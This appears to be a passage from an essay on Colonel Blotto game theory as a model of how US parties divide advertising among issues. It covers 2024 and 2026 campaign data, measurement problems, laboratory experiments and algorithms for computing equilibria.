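A score of 69 is almost exactly what the auction rule predicts for equal budgets, but the match is probably a coincidence. Under the auction rule, chance decides which party puts more into an issue, but the leads in 2024 were predictable from the parties' reputations. The Democrats led on abortion and health care, and the Republicans led on immigration. The same leads appeared in that autumn's Senate races. Ridout and colleagues report that 46 per cent of pro-Republican Senate advertisements mentioned immigration, against 15 per cent of pro-Democratic ones. For health care, the figures were 26 and 39 per cent.

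The candidates' own advertisements, excluding those of their allies, show both overlap and avoidance. Taxes and the cost of living were the top two issues for both candidates. Harris mentioned each in about 40 per cent of her broadcasts, while Trump mentioned the cost of living in 75 per cent and taxes in 59 per cent. But Trump never mentioned abortion in his general-election advertising, while Harris mentioned it in 23 per cent of hers. Trump mentioned policies on LGBTQ people, mostly transgender people, in 16 per cent of his broadcasts, and Harris never did.

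Neither version of Blotto explains these silences well. Under the lottery rule, parties spend some money on every issue that is worth anything. Under the auction rule, only the poorer party skips issues, yet Harris's side spent more on television and radio than Trump's, $763 million against $655 million. Priming explains the silences easily, but it explains the shared emphasis on prices and taxes less well. The condition in the previous section would produce this mixture if voters' opinions of the parties were firm on abortion and soft on the economy, which is plausible but which nobody measured.

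The candidates also changed subjects as the campaign went on. Between 12 and 25 August, about half of Harris's advertising broadcasts mentioned immigration and about half mentioned public safety, both favourite Republican topics. Most of these advertisements promoted her own record, and Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, concluded that Democrats saw some value in addressing the issues Republicans wanted to run on. Harris seems to have been trying to win an issue from her rival, as Blotto players do.

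Only 13 per cent of Harris's broadcasts over the general-election campaign mentioned immigration. In September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Democratic, Republican TV Ads Almost Equal in Number*, Trump largely dropped immigration too, and both candidates concentrated on the economy. They diverged in the final three weeks, when 40 to 60 per cent of Harris's broadcasts mentioned abortion and Trump returned to immigration.

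If Seeberg's pattern also held within a single campaign, the candidates should have moved closer together in the issues they emphasized toward the end. The same should have happened if voters' priorities become harder to change as election day approaches, as the previous section suggested. In 2024, however, the candidates moved further apart. Perhaps both had given up on persuasion by then and wanted to get their own supporters to the polls, a motive that none of these models includes.

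### The 2026 midterms

In the next congressional campaign, the parties' advertisements overlapped on some issues where they had previously differed. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) covers local broadcast advertising from January 2025 to 2 August 2026, including the primaries.

| Issue | Senate, pro-Democratic | Senate, pro-Republican | House, pro-Democratic | House, pro-Republican |
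|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 28.6% | 37.7% | 26.0% | 40.2% |
| Police and racial violence | 30.5% | 36.1% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Cost of living | 28.2% | 10.0% | 36.2% | 19.4% |
| Health care | 24.5% | 12.5% | 34.6% | under 9% |
| Taxes | 17.0% | 27.4% | 18.0% | 31.9% |
| Military | 12.4% | 25.1% | 14.3% | 29.9% |
| Abortion | 4.6% | 1.9% | 15.0% | 2.9% |

Immigration and policing were the top two issues for both parties in Senate races. The parties differed more in House races, where Democrats focused most on prices and health care and Republicans on immigration and taxes.

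Between 2024 and 2026, the Democrats replaced the Republicans as the party that talked more about the cost of living. In the autumn of 2024, when a Democrat was president, inflation appeared in 20 per cent of pro-Republican House advertisements and only 8 per cent of pro-Democratic ones, according to Ridout and colleagues. By 2026 a Republican was president, and the Democrats talked about prices almost twice as often as the Republicans. The two sets of figures use different categories and aren't strictly comparable, but the reversal is too large for that to explain. It is a good example of Petrocik's lease. A Blotto model could reproduce it only by assuming that the issue's value, or the parties' head starts, had changed.

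A party can quickly shift its advertising away from an issue it is strong on. Abortion appeared in 36 per cent of pro-Democratic Senate advertisements in the autumn of 2024, but in fewer than 5 per cent in the 2026 campaign up to August.

Up to August, 65 per cent of Republican advertisements for federal office featured Trump, nearly always with approval. But Associated Press' *Trump wants the midterms to be all about himself* (2026), an analysis of data from the tracking firm AdImpact, reports that Democrats mentioned him far more than Republicans did in the autumn. From 1 September to mid-October, Democrats spent more than $163 million on nearly 180,000 advertisements that mentioned him, while Republicans spent $11 million on 16,000. Among dozens of issue categories in House and Senate races, Trump ranked fourth for Democrats and thirty-third for Republicans.

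This is close to what the priming game predicts. A topic helps a party if the party does better on it than it does overall, which depends on the voters it is addressing. Praise for Trump helped candidates who needed Republican primary voters, but hurt them once they faced the whole electorate. The lottery rule fits poorly. Republicans had spent or reserved $2.2 billion for the final stretch across all races, compared with the Democrats' $1.8 billion, so the rule predicts that they would outspend Democrats on every issue, but on this issue they spent about 7 cents for every Democratic dollar.

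For years, the parties gave government ethics about the same attention. Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) compares the same five weeks of every general election since 2012. Through 2024, the gap between the parties averaged less than three percentage points in both House and Senate races, and attention from both parties peaked around 2016. In 2026, the issue appeared in 30 per cent of pro-Democratic Senate advertisements and 6 per cent of pro-Republican ones. In House races, where a computer classified the advertisements from their sound alone, the figures were 28 and 19 per cent. Whether a study finds convergence or divergence on ethics therefore depends on which years and races it covers.

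In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to discuss. The economy came first with 29 per cent, including 15 per cent for the cost of living, followed by government ethics and reform with 9 per cent, immigration with 7 per cent and health care with 5 per cent. If these answers measured the value of each issue, under the lottery rule both parties would talk about the cost of living about twice as much as immigration. But Republican Senate advertisements up to August mentioned immigration nearly four times as often as the cost of living. The comparison is rough, because the issue voters most want to hear about may not be the one that would change their vote.

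The same survey helps to test Riker's dispersion principle, which predicts that both parties will drop an issue on which neither has an advantage. Pew Research Center found that neither party had an advantage on economic issues, yet the cost of living and taxes were the most common issues in congressional advertising that September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026). A Blotto player would spend on an important issue where the parties are level, so I think this is the best evidence for the Blotto reading in the advertising data. It isn't conclusive, since the revelation incentive would also lead both parties to address an issue that so many voters care about.

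### Problems of measurement

Broad categories make parties look more alike. If we sort the eight issues of 2024 into two groups, with inflation, housing and energy in one and the rest in the other, the convergence score rises from 69 to 89, even though the advertisements are the same. Merging categories can never lower the score, and it raises the score whenever each party leads on one of the merged issues. Comparisons over time are therefore risky. One widely used record of television advertising had 63 issue categories in 2012 and 100 in 2020, and that change alone could make the parties seem to drift apart.

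A shared label can also hide opposite messages. Among the messages counted under policing in the 2026 figures, those from Democrats often complained about overreach by ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, while those from Republicans praised the police and accused their opponents of wanting to defund them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that in the first half of the year, "immigration" was the Republicans' second-largest category of advertising spending and "ICE" was the Democrats' third-largest. The parties will appear to converge if a researcher merges these two labels, and to diverge otherwise.

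Even when both candidates discuss the same policy, one may be promoting a plan while the other attacks it, so voters hear only one side's proposal and have no alternative to compare it with. This point comes from an analysis of all the advertisements that the presidential candidates aired in 2000 and 2004 (LSE, 2014). The analysis also found that overlap in the issues the candidates discussed seemed to confuse people with little interest in politics.

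National totals can suggest that the parties are competing on an issue even when few voters see advertisements about it from both sides. Michigan Public reports that Republican advertisements about immigration ran in 88 races and Democratic ones in 20, so in at least 68 races only Republicans advertised on the issue. Blotto describes two rivals in the same contest, so the score should be calculated for each race and then averaged.

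The share of speech a party gives each issue doesn't work like a budget in the Blotto game, where a unit used on one issue isn't available for another. A single advertisement can address several issues at once. One from the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff blamed his opponent for the war in Iran, petrol prices, tariffs, grocery prices and health insurance premiums, and tied all of them to Trump. Coders would count a mention of each issue, and each mention would count as much as a whole advertisement about that issue. Measuring the seconds given to each issue would be better, though still imperfect if the advertisement's main point is how the issues are connected.

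A party does not have a single budget controlled by one person. Outside groups paid for more than 80 per cent of the advertising in the Texas Senate race in September 2026. In September 2024, Trump's own campaign talked about the economy while an allied group, Make America Great Again, kept advertising on immigration. Adding the two together gives a balanced allocation that nobody chose. According to a scholar interviewed by Michigan Public, some early advertisements are aimed mainly at donors, activists and local candidates rather than voters, and signal the direction a party wants to take.

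A war or a scandal can lead both parties to focus on an issue at the same time, which looks like the convergence that the lottery rule predicts. Following the parties week by week helps only a little in telling the two apart. In Senate races, LSE (2015) shows the two candidates' advertisements about taxes rising and falling at about the same times, and treats this as a sign of dialogue. But the graph counts advertisements, and campaigns usually air more of every kind as election day approaches, so the two lines could rise together even if each candidate ignored the other.

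*Competition and the Dynamics of Issue Convergence* argues that how much a candidate emphasizes an issue depends on how much the opponent emphasizes it and on how close the race is. If candidates do respond to each other this way, the basic Blotto game has the timing wrong, because its players choose simultaneously and can't revise their plans.

The result on each issue is still missing, because neither advertising records nor election returns contain it. Yamshchikov and Rezagholi assumed these results in their study of party platforms. Surveys can provide better evidence, but only if researchers interview the same people before and after the campaign.

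### A study that could separate the models

Researchers would need many races, since the auction rule makes predictions about how choices vary and one campaign shows only one choice. Senate races over several elections would do. The study could run as follows:

1. Before the campaign, ask voters in each state how important each issue is to them and which party they prefer on it.
2. Record the cost of every advertisement and the seconds it gives to each issue. Fix the list of issues in advance, in a broad and a narrow version, and analyse the candidates' own advertisements separately from those of outside groups.
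3. Compare each candidate's division of spending with the survey answers and with the opponent's division.
4. Look for races in which one side's budget suddenly changed for reasons unrelated to the issues, for example because a national group moved its money to another state.
5. Interview the same voters again after the campaign.

In the third step, pure priming predicts that each candidate will spend on the issues where the first survey shows that candidate has an advantage, and that the opponent will spend on others. Under the lottery rule, an issue's importance alone should explain the share of the budget each candidate spends on it, at least where neither has a head start. Under the auction rule, these shares should still vary a lot after accounting for importance and reputation. With equal budgets and seven equally important issues, a candidate's share on any one issue under this rule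 should average 14.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points across races, and should be unrelated to the opponent's share.

The fourth step separates the two Blotto rules more directly. When a candidate becomes poorer than the opponent, the lottery rule predicts that the candidate will spend less on every issue in the same proportions, while the auction rule predicts that the candidate will begin to skip issues. Kaplan and colleagues' result could also reflect candidates saving on production costs. To rule this out, researchers should check whether candidates with the same budget in different races skip different issues. If they all drop the least important ones, production costs are probably the reason.

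The last step is to test the underlying assumption that spending can win an issue. This requires comparing voters who saw different amounts of advertising for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Ridout and colleagues found such voters in the 2024 presidential race by using television markets that cross state borders, where people in safe states next to a battleground received advertisements meant for their neighbours. In those counties, an extra 1,000 broadcasts for Harris was associated with a gain of only 0.08 percentage points in her vote share compared with Joe Biden's in 2020, and advertising from October onwards had no detectable effect.

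Effects on individual issues may be just as small. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 39,000 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference in the share who prefer a given party on health care. Interviewing the same people twice reduces that number, as does an experiment that shows advertisements directly to volunteers. If the effect were five points, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough.

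## Would real campaigners randomise as the theory requires?

Under the auction rule, each party should divide its effort at random and keep the result secret until its rival has chosen too. Real campaigns do nearly the opposite. They last for months, and their advertisements are public from the first broadcast. Their managers can usually give a reason for every theme they stress, and it is hard to imagine them telling donors that they chose one at random.

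This problem doesn't arise under the lottery rule with a count objective, because neither party randomises or needs to hide anything. But if a small lead can win an issue outright, either the parties randomise in a looser sense than the theory requires, or the theory is wrong about how they behave.

### What a mixed strategy could mean

Laslier (2000), in *Interpretation of electoral mixed strategies*, pointed out that a mixed strategy in an electoral game can represent a party campaigning on several alternatives at once, with more emphasis on some than on others, rather than choosing one at random. Each voter identifies the party with one alternative, and the number who identify it with a given alternative is proportional to that alternative's importance in the platform. If tax cuts make up 60 per cent of a platform and hospitals 40 per cent, 60 per cent of voters identify the party with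 tax cuts and the rest with hospitals.

We can apply this to Blotto by treating each whole allocation as an alternative. In the ten-unit example, party A rolled a die to choose between (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 5) and (2, 6, 2), and party B replied with (5, 0, 5). On Laslier's reading, a third of the voters see each of A's allocations. B then leads on two of the three issues among two thirds of the voters and draws among the rest. These proportions involve no chance, but they match the average result over many rolls of the die.

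Campaigns do send different messages to different audiences, so this reading has some appeal. But A must still keep B from knowing which voters see which allocation. If B knows that A uses (4, 3, 3) in Pennsylvania and (0, 5, 5) in Arizona, B can beat each one separately. The reading also suits a party that wants as many votes as possible better than one that needs a majority, because it turns a chance of winning into a share of the voters.

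A mixed strategy can also describe a rival's uncertainty. A's managers may choose to campaign on taxes rather than crime because of a private poll, a donor's wishes or an argument in a meeting. B can't see these reasons, so the choice looks random to B. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that this reading holds for almost all games with finitely many strategies. If players have a little private information about their own payoffs, each can have a definite best choice and still appear to their rivals to behave almost exactly as a mixed equilibrium requires.

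It is more plausible that a campaign could keep its choice of issues secret than its choice of states. American television stations have to publish records of the political airtime they sell, so before a candidate's advertisements run, a rival can find out where they will air but not what they will be about. But the secret lasts only until the first broadcast, and a party that repeats the same advertisement for six weeks gives its rival plenty of time to reply.

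The probabilities could instead describe many campaigns taken together. Suppose a hundred candidates each follow a fixed plan, and the plans occur in the equilibrium proportions. A rival who knew only those proportions would do no better than against a single candidate who randomised. Real rivals also know which candidate they face and can look up what she stressed last time.

The most cautious reading treats the equilibrium as a guarantee. With equal budgets and seven equal issues, the equilibrium strategy guarantees a party an average of 3.5 issues whatever its rival does. A fixed plan guarantees only one, since a rival who knows it can give up the issue on which the party spends most and outspend it on the other six. The theory then shows how much a predictable party risks, but not whether the party will be predictable or whether its rival will notice.

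### What is it worth to see the rival's plan?

In *Blotto Politics*, Washburn examined how the contest for a majority of electoral votes changes with what the parties know about each other's spending. In the first of three situations, one party knows its rival's spending plan. In the second, both parties spend continuously and watch each other's spending build up. In the third, the only one that resembles a Blotto game, neither party knows anything about the other's spending. Washburn concluded that much depends on which situation the parties are in.

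The table shows how large the difference can be in a simpler case, where all battlefields count equally, neither party has a head start and the rival has 100 units. It gives the budget a party must exceed to be certain of winning a majority.

| Number of battlefields | If the party knows the rival's plan | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 150 |
| 7 | 57.1 | 175 |
| 51 | 51.0 | 196 |

A party that knows its rival's plan only has to outspend it on the majority of battlefields where the rival has spent least, which takes the most money if the rival has spread its spending evenly. A party that doesn't know the plan needs 175 units to be certain of winning, because it must spend enough that its rival can't afford to outspend it on any four battlefields. Knowing the plan therefore cuts the budget needed for certain victory by about two thirds.

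Knowing the opponent's plan also helps when parties aim to win as many issues as possible. With budgets of 100 and 60 and seven issues, the weaker party wins 2.1 issues on average if both plans are secret. It could win four if it saw the stronger party's plan, and it would win none if the stronger party saw the weaker party's plan.

Real campaigns are closest to the case where spending gradually becomes visible. Under the auction rule, each party then has a reason to wait, because it can use unspent money to respond to its rival's moves. If both parties could hold back all their money until the last moment, they would be playing the original game with hidden plans again.

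### Months of campaigning instead of one move

Candidates have another reason to spend late, which is that voters forget advertisements. In a model published in 2024, Acharya, Grillo and colleagues, in *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests*, divided a campaign into periods, such as weeks, and let each candidate decide how much of a fixed budget to spend in each. Candidate A's lead in the polls changes according to

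$$Z_{t+1}=p(x_t,y_t)+\delta Z_t+\varepsilon_t .$$

Here $Z_t$ is the lead at the start of week *t*, $p$ is the effect of the two candidates' spending that week, $\varepsilon_t$ stands for random events, and $\delta$ is the fraction of a lead that carries over from one week to the next. Whoever is ahead on election day wins.

If 86 per cent of a lead survives each week, only 19 per cent of what a candidate gains in the first week of a twelve-week campaign is left at the end. That favours late spending. But each extra dollar in a given week achieves less than the one before, which favours an even spread. The balance between the two gives a single equilibrium, in pure strategies, with two simple features when scaling up both candidates' spending scales the effect in a regular way:

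- Both candidates spend the same share of their remaining money each week.
- Both increase their spending at the same constant rate. If only the ratio of their spending matters, that rate is $1/\delta$ per week.

When $\delta$ is 0.86, spending grows by 16 per cent a week. A candidate with 100 units spends 3.2 in the first week and 16.6 in the last, while a rival with 60 units spends 1.9 and 10.

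Neither candidate reacts to the polls. A scandal may make A much less likely to win, but it changes the value of spending by the same amount in every remaining week, so A has no reason to move money between weeks. Acharya and colleagues also show that spending follows the same path if the candidates see the polls imperfectly, or if one of them moves before the other each week. Watching the rival is therefore worth nothing in equilibrium. (The polls do matter if candidates value leftover money. Both then spend less as the race becomes lopsided.)

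This conclusion comes from assuming that each extra dollar has a smooth and diminishing effect, which rules out the auction rule, and not from the length of the campaign. Under the auction rule, where a lead of one unit wins an issue outright, months of open campaigning would make a plan harder to hide, but secrecy would be no less useful.

An extension of the model connects it to the one-shot game. Acharya and colleagues let candidates divide each week's money among separate audiences, such as media markets. If we replace the audiences with issues and each candidate tries to maximise a weighted sum of leads, both candidates divide their money between issues *j* and *k* in the ratio

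$$\frac{x_{j,t}}{x_{k,t}}=\frac{w_j}{w_k}\left(\frac{\delta_j}{\delta_k}\right)^{T-1-t},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of issue *j*, $\delta_j$ is the fraction of a lead on it that survives each week, and *T* is the number of weeks, counted from zero. In the last week the exponent is zero, so spending is proportional to weight, exactly as in Friedman's solution. Suppose health care and crime have equal weight, but 95 per cent of a lead on health care survives each week and only 85 per cent of a lead on crime. In a twelve-week campaign, both candidates spend 3.4 times as much on health care as on crime in the first week, and equal amounts in the last. A shift in emphasis during a campaign can therefore be part of a fixed plan.

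The model fits the timing of real spending moderately well. Acharya and colleagues examined television advertising in 601 races for the House, the Senate and governorships between 2000 and 2014. In 80 per cent of the weeks, the shares of their remaining money that the two candidates spent were within ten percentage points of each other. This figure overstates the fit, because early in a campaign candidates spend only about 2 per cent of their money a week, so their shares can hardly differ by ten points. In the second-last full week, when candidates spent on average 38 per cent of what they had left, the shares were that close in 62 per cent of races. The typical candidate increased spending by 16 per cent a week, but the rate varied, whereas the model predicts a constant one.

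These records show when candidates spent their money but not which issues they spent it on. We need experiments to see how people divide a budget among battlefields when they know the rules.

### Blotto in the laboratory

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action*, ran an online tournament in which each player divided 120 troops among six battlefields. The players were 4,605 students from game theory classes in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of an Israeli business newspaper. Each chose one allocation, which was matched against every other player's in the same tournament. No player had to randomise, so the tournament is a real example of a mixed strategy as variation in choices across a population.

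Players can't compare all of the about 250 million possible allocations. Arad and Rubinstein propose that people instead decide on a few features of an allocation, one at a time, and reason about each in steps. A player might start with the obvious choice of 20 troops on every battlefield. The next step is to expect this from others and beat it by putting 24 on each of five battlefields. A player who expects that too might concentrate on four. The player then decides separately which battlefields to abandon and how many troops to leave there, since one or two might beat a rival's zero.

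The most successful allocations seemed to reflect two or three steps of reasoning about the two main features. Arad and Penczynski later had people play in teams and studied the messages they exchanged. Almost all of the players thought about features rather than whole allocations. Campaign managers could plausibly reason in the same way about how many issues to stress and how much token attention to give the rest.

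However, the tournament is a poor test of the standard equilibrium. Both players lose a tied battlefield, so two players who spread their troops evenly score nothing against each other. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) explains that under this rule the game is not constant-sum, so the usual solution doesn't apply.

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta tested this more directly in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*. They gave two players unequal budgets and equally valuable battlefields, and compared the auction and lottery rules. Under the auction rule, the poorer players left some battlefields empty and varied which ones, while the richer players put irregular but positive amounts on all of them. Under the lottery rule, both spread their resources evenly. The players' behaviour matched the theory except in some details.

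In a 2017 experiment, Duffy and Matros kept the lottery rule but changed the objective. At the University of Pittsburgh, 144 students each divided 120 tokens among four prizes, against an opponent with the same budget. Each student played 20 rounds under a count objective and 20 under a majority objective. The prizes were worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 points for half of the students, and 45, 25, 20 and 10 for the others.

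| Prize | Majority objective: predicted | Majority objective: average | Count objective: predicted | Count objective: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 34.7 | 42 | 44.6 |
| 30 | 40 | 45.1 | 36 | 39.7 |
| 25 | 40 | 35.9 | 30 | 27.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.3 | 12 | 8.0 |
| | | | | |
| 45 | 60 | 58.9 | 54 | 60.1 |
| 25 | 20 | 22.7 | 30 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 19.4 | 24 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.9 | 12 | 9.0 |

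The result is clearest for the smallest prize, which is worth 10 points in both sets but can decide who has a majority only in the second. Under the majority objective, students put about 4 tokens on it in the first set and 19 in the second. Their average allocations were close to a power index, although few of them can have calculated one.

Individual students were much less consistent. In the first set, more than half of the bids on the useless prize under the majority objective were above zero. Students also spent more on the prize worth 30 than on the one worth 35, although the two are equally decisive. Duffy and Matros suggest that the students expected their opponents to go for the largest prize and tried to avoid it.

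The students' choices varied a good deal even though the theory prescribed one fixed allocation here. Whatever caused that variation could also make real candidates' spending on issues vary unpredictably from race to race, so such variation alone isn't evidence for the auction rule.

Under the auction rule, a majority objective is harder for players as well as theorists. *Majoritarian Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields*, by Montero, Possajennikov, Sefton and Turocy, describes an experiment on Young's lobbying model in which politicians have different numbers of votes.

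### A committee of Blotto's lieutenants

The experiment closest to competition over policy issues concerns voting in committees. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, consider a committee in which the same majority disagrees with the same minority on every issue. With one vote per member on each issue, the minority always loses. Under storable votes, their alternative, each member gets as many votes as there are issues and may divide them freely. The side with more votes on an issue wins it, and a coin toss settles ties.

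This is Blotto under the auction rule with a count objective, so the minority needs to concentrate its votes unpredictably. Unlike in standard Blotto, no single player controls a side's votes, and each member decides alone where to cast a few of them.

The usual solution makes a wide range of totals on each issue equally likely. When a group has no commander and its many members choose independently, their total tends to fall near the middle of the range, so they can't reproduce that solution without talking to each other. But large groups can have equilibria in pure strategies. Suppose four members face five over three issues, with three votes each. The minority puts six votes on each of two issues, and the majority puts all fifteen on the third. This is an equilibrium because no member can change any result by moving three votes, and the smaller group wins two of the three issues.

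In this equilibrium each side leaves the other's issues alone, which looks just like issue divergence but involves no priming. Casella and colleagues doubt that people would find such an equilibrium, since it takes a lot of coordination. But they suggest that the game without commanders might apply to American campaign spending, with its many separate political action committees. A party whose allied groups each control a small budget may stay on its own issues simply because no single group can win one of the rival party's issues.

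One analysis of small committees concentrates on simpler strategies. Suppose a minority of one faces a majority of two over four issues, and each member has four votes. The majority members each put one vote on every issue, so each issue gets two majority votes. The minority member picks two issues at random and puts two votes on each. She ties on both and wins one of the four issues on average.

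Casella and colleagues also prove that the minority can sometimes win without following an exact strategy. As long as the majority isn't too large, it is enough for each minority member to concentrate votes on few enough issues and pick those issues at random. This holds even if the minority's members divide their votes differently and the majority coordinates its best possible reply.

In an experiment to test the theory, 135 students at Columbia University distributed balls among four urns. Each committee had two opposing groups, with one member against two, two against three, or two against four. Each session had ten rounds without communication, followed by ten in which members of the same group could chat for two minutes before choosing. The computer reshuffled the committees after every round.

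When group members could not communicate, the theory predicted that the minority would win 25 per cent of the urns at each group size. It won 26 per cent with one member against two, 33 per cent with two against three and 24 per cent with two against four. When members could chat, the prediction for two against three rose to a third, because a group that can coordinate can play the ordinary Blotto solution, and the minority won 33 per cent. At the other two sizes it won about a quarter, also as predicted.

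The students got these results without playing the equilibrium. In the rounds without chat, at least 40 per cent of the choices on each side differed from it. Minority members almost always understood that they had to concentrate their balls, and only 7 of the 48 ever put balls in more than two urns. Majority members seemed less sure what to do. Some covered every urn, as they should in theory, and others tried to guess which urns the minority would choose.

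The chat didn't bring play closer to the theory in the larger groups. When a minority of two faced a majority of three, the majority should have put only odd numbers of balls in an urn, but the most common number was four. In one round, three majority members agreed to put three balls in every urn because they thought the minority was "not smart enough" to put four in each of two urns, but the minority did so and won both.

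Casella and colleagues tested whether the minority won because it was unpredictable or because the majority played badly. They recorded how often minority groups used each allocation in a session, and calculated the best reply of a majority that knew these frequencies. With one against two and no chat, the minority would still have won 22 per cent of the urns against this reply, compared with the 26 per cent it actually won. Across all the treatments, this guaranteed share ranged from 16 to 28 per cent. By concentrating their votes and varying their targets, the students came fairly close to the share that the equilibrium guarantees.

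### From students to parties

A party could probably manage that much too. It would need only a habit of concentrating on a few issues and changing some of them between campaigns. This makes the objection that parties don't consciously randomise less serious. It also means a party that wins as often as the equilibrium predicts may not be playing it.

A bigger obstacle to applying these results is that the committees were reshuffled between rounds. A majority member who noticed that a particular opponent liked the first two urns would probably face someone else in the next round. Casella and colleagues acknowledge that the random make-up of the groups made them less predictable. Parties, by contrast, face the same rival for decades and employ people to study it.

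Laboratory players also know what each battlefield is worth and what it takes to win it, because the experimenter tells them. Four balls in an urn beat three under the rules of the game, but no experiment of this kind can show that four advertisements on health care beat three, or that advertising leaves the importance of health care unchanged. The experiments are evidence about how people would compete if issues worked like battlefields, but not about whether issues work that way.

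A new experiment could address both problems. The same two players would face each other for twenty rounds, and each would see everything the other had done. In half of the sessions, spending on an issue would also raise its value for both players, as priming does. If the weaker player won well below the predicted share once her opponent had had time to study her, the guarantee would be much less useful to a real party than it was to the students at Columbia.

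## Can the game be solved for several parties and many issues?

With two parties, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a party at least its equilibrium payoff whatever its rival does, because one party can gain only what the other loses. This guarantee no longer holds with three parties. Even if all three agree on what the issues are worth, so that their payoffs still add up to a constant, any two can gain together at the expense of the third.

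Suppose three parties each have 100 units to allocate across seven equally valuable issues under the auction rule. In equilibrium, each wins 2.33 issues on average. If A keeps to its equilibrium strategy while B and C divide the issues between them, B can put 33.3 units on each of three issues and C can put 25 on each of the other four. B wins 2.65 issues on average and C wins 3.06, which leaves A with only 1.30. This doesn't contradict the equilibrium, because B and C changed their strategies together. Two parties that expect to govern together might well coordinate this way.

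With more rivals, a party can also win an issue with a smaller share of the total spending on it. Against one rival, it needs more than half. Against two, just over a third can be enough, and against nine, just over a tenth.

### An exact budget for three or more parties

In Myerson's solution for many candidates, the budget holds only on average. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* gives equilibria in which every draw fits the budget, provided that all the parties have the same budget *B*. With three parties, no issue may be worth more than a third of the total value *V*. With any larger number of parties *k*, it must be possible to sort the issues into *k* groups of equal value. Spending on an issue worth $v_j$ then follows Myerson's distribution, scaled to the issue's value:

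$$F(x)=\left(\frac{V x}{k\,v_j B}\right)^{1/(k-1)},\qquad 0\le x\le \frac{k\,v_j B}{V}.$$

With three parties and seven equal issues, a party spends up to 42.9 units on an issue, compared with 28.6 with two parties. It spends less than one unit on a given issue 15 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent with two parties.

Spending is much more concentrated with seven parties. Half the time, a party spends less than 1.6 of its 100 units on a given issue. In 76 per cent of campaigns, it spends more than half its budget on one issue.

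The method for three parties resembles the dome that Gross and Wagner used. A party picks a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and squares its three coordinates. The squares add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem, so they divide a budget exactly among three equal issues. For more issues, the sphere sits in a space with one dimension per issue, turned so that each issue gets its proper share on average, and the party squares the point's coordinates in that space.

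The method for four or more parties is more restrictive. With four parties and eight equal issues, each party sorts the issues into four pairs and spends the same amount on both issues in a pair. The method doesn't cover seven equal issues, because they can't be divided into four groups of equal value. It also doesn't cover unequal budgets, which is a serious gap for any country where large parties compete with small ones.

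*The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* also covers a simpler version, suggested for local elections and party primaries, in which each candidate just chooses which issues to campaign on. The candidates who choose an issue share its value equally, and if nobody chooses it, all the candidates share it. When there are only two candidates, both always choose the most valuable issues. With more candidates, minor issues are more likely to be chosen. Suppose each candidate has time for one issue, and the economy is worth 1 and parks 0.4. Three candidates would all choose the economy. With four, each would choose parks 9 per cent of the time, and with ten, 27 per cent.

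### Two parties and 1.7 billion allocations

Where no formula applies, a computer may still find an equilibrium. The difficulty is the number of allocations. A party can divide *N* whole units among *K* issues in

$$\binom{N+K-1}{K-1}$$

ways. That is 66 for ten units and three issues, but 1,705,904,746 for 100 units and seven issues. An eighth issue would raise it to 26 billion. A rival with 60 units has another 91 million allocations over the seven issues, so a table of every possible encounter would have about 155 quadrillion entries.

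Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, credit Ahmadinejad and colleagues with the first method that avoids such a table. It works roughly as follows:

1. Describe a strategy only by its marginal distributions. For 100 units and seven issues, this takes 707 probabilities, one for each amount from 0 to 100 on each issue.
2. Check that some mixed strategy has these probabilities and always spends exactly 100 units.
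3. Find the rival's best reply, and adjust the probabilities until that reply earns the rival as little as possible.

The second step requires a very large number of conditions. The method's running time is proportional to $N^{12}K^4$, so doubling both budgets multiplies it by about 4,000.

Behnezhad and colleagues replaced those conditions with a network. Each junction represents the amount a party has spent after a certain number of issues, and each link a possible amount to spend on the next issue. An allocation is a route from "nothing spent" to "everything spent". A mixed strategy divides a total probability of 1 among the routes, and the main condition is that as much probability leaves each junction as enters it. For 100 units and seven issues, the calculation uses about 26,000 links instead of 1.7 billion routes. The rival's best reply is the most valuable route through its own network,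 which a computer can find one issue at a time.

On a dual-core processor, this method solved a game with 20 battlefields and 30 units on each side in just over nine minutes. When all battlefields were equal, the payoffs were very close to those given by Roberson's formula for divisible budgets. The method is therefore more useful when issues differ in value or in how spending determines who wins them.

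*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) extends the network method to battlefields where the players make a second choice after dividing their resources. On health care, for instance, a party could choose between promoting its own plan and attacking its rival's. The game remains manageable if the parties add up their results across issues, but it may have no equilibrium if a party cares only about its worst result.

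### Many parties with different priorities

The network method requires a constant-sum game with a single rival, where a party does as well as possible by limiting what its rival can gain from its best reply. With three parties, A's expected payoff also depends on the products of B's and C's probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear.

*The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) gives a small example. A large party has three units, two small parties have one each, and the parties value three issues differently. In one equilibrium, the large party gives up the first issue. It puts one unit on the second issue and two on the third with probability $(-73+\sqrt{8689})/70$, or about 0.29, and otherwise puts two on the second and one on the third. That probability is irrational, so a computer that works with fractions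 can only approximate this equilibrium.

Bichler and Ghosh prove that even a good approximation is hard to find when there are many players with different values. The problem is at least as hard as any in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally fast method. Finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game is one of the hardest problems in this class.

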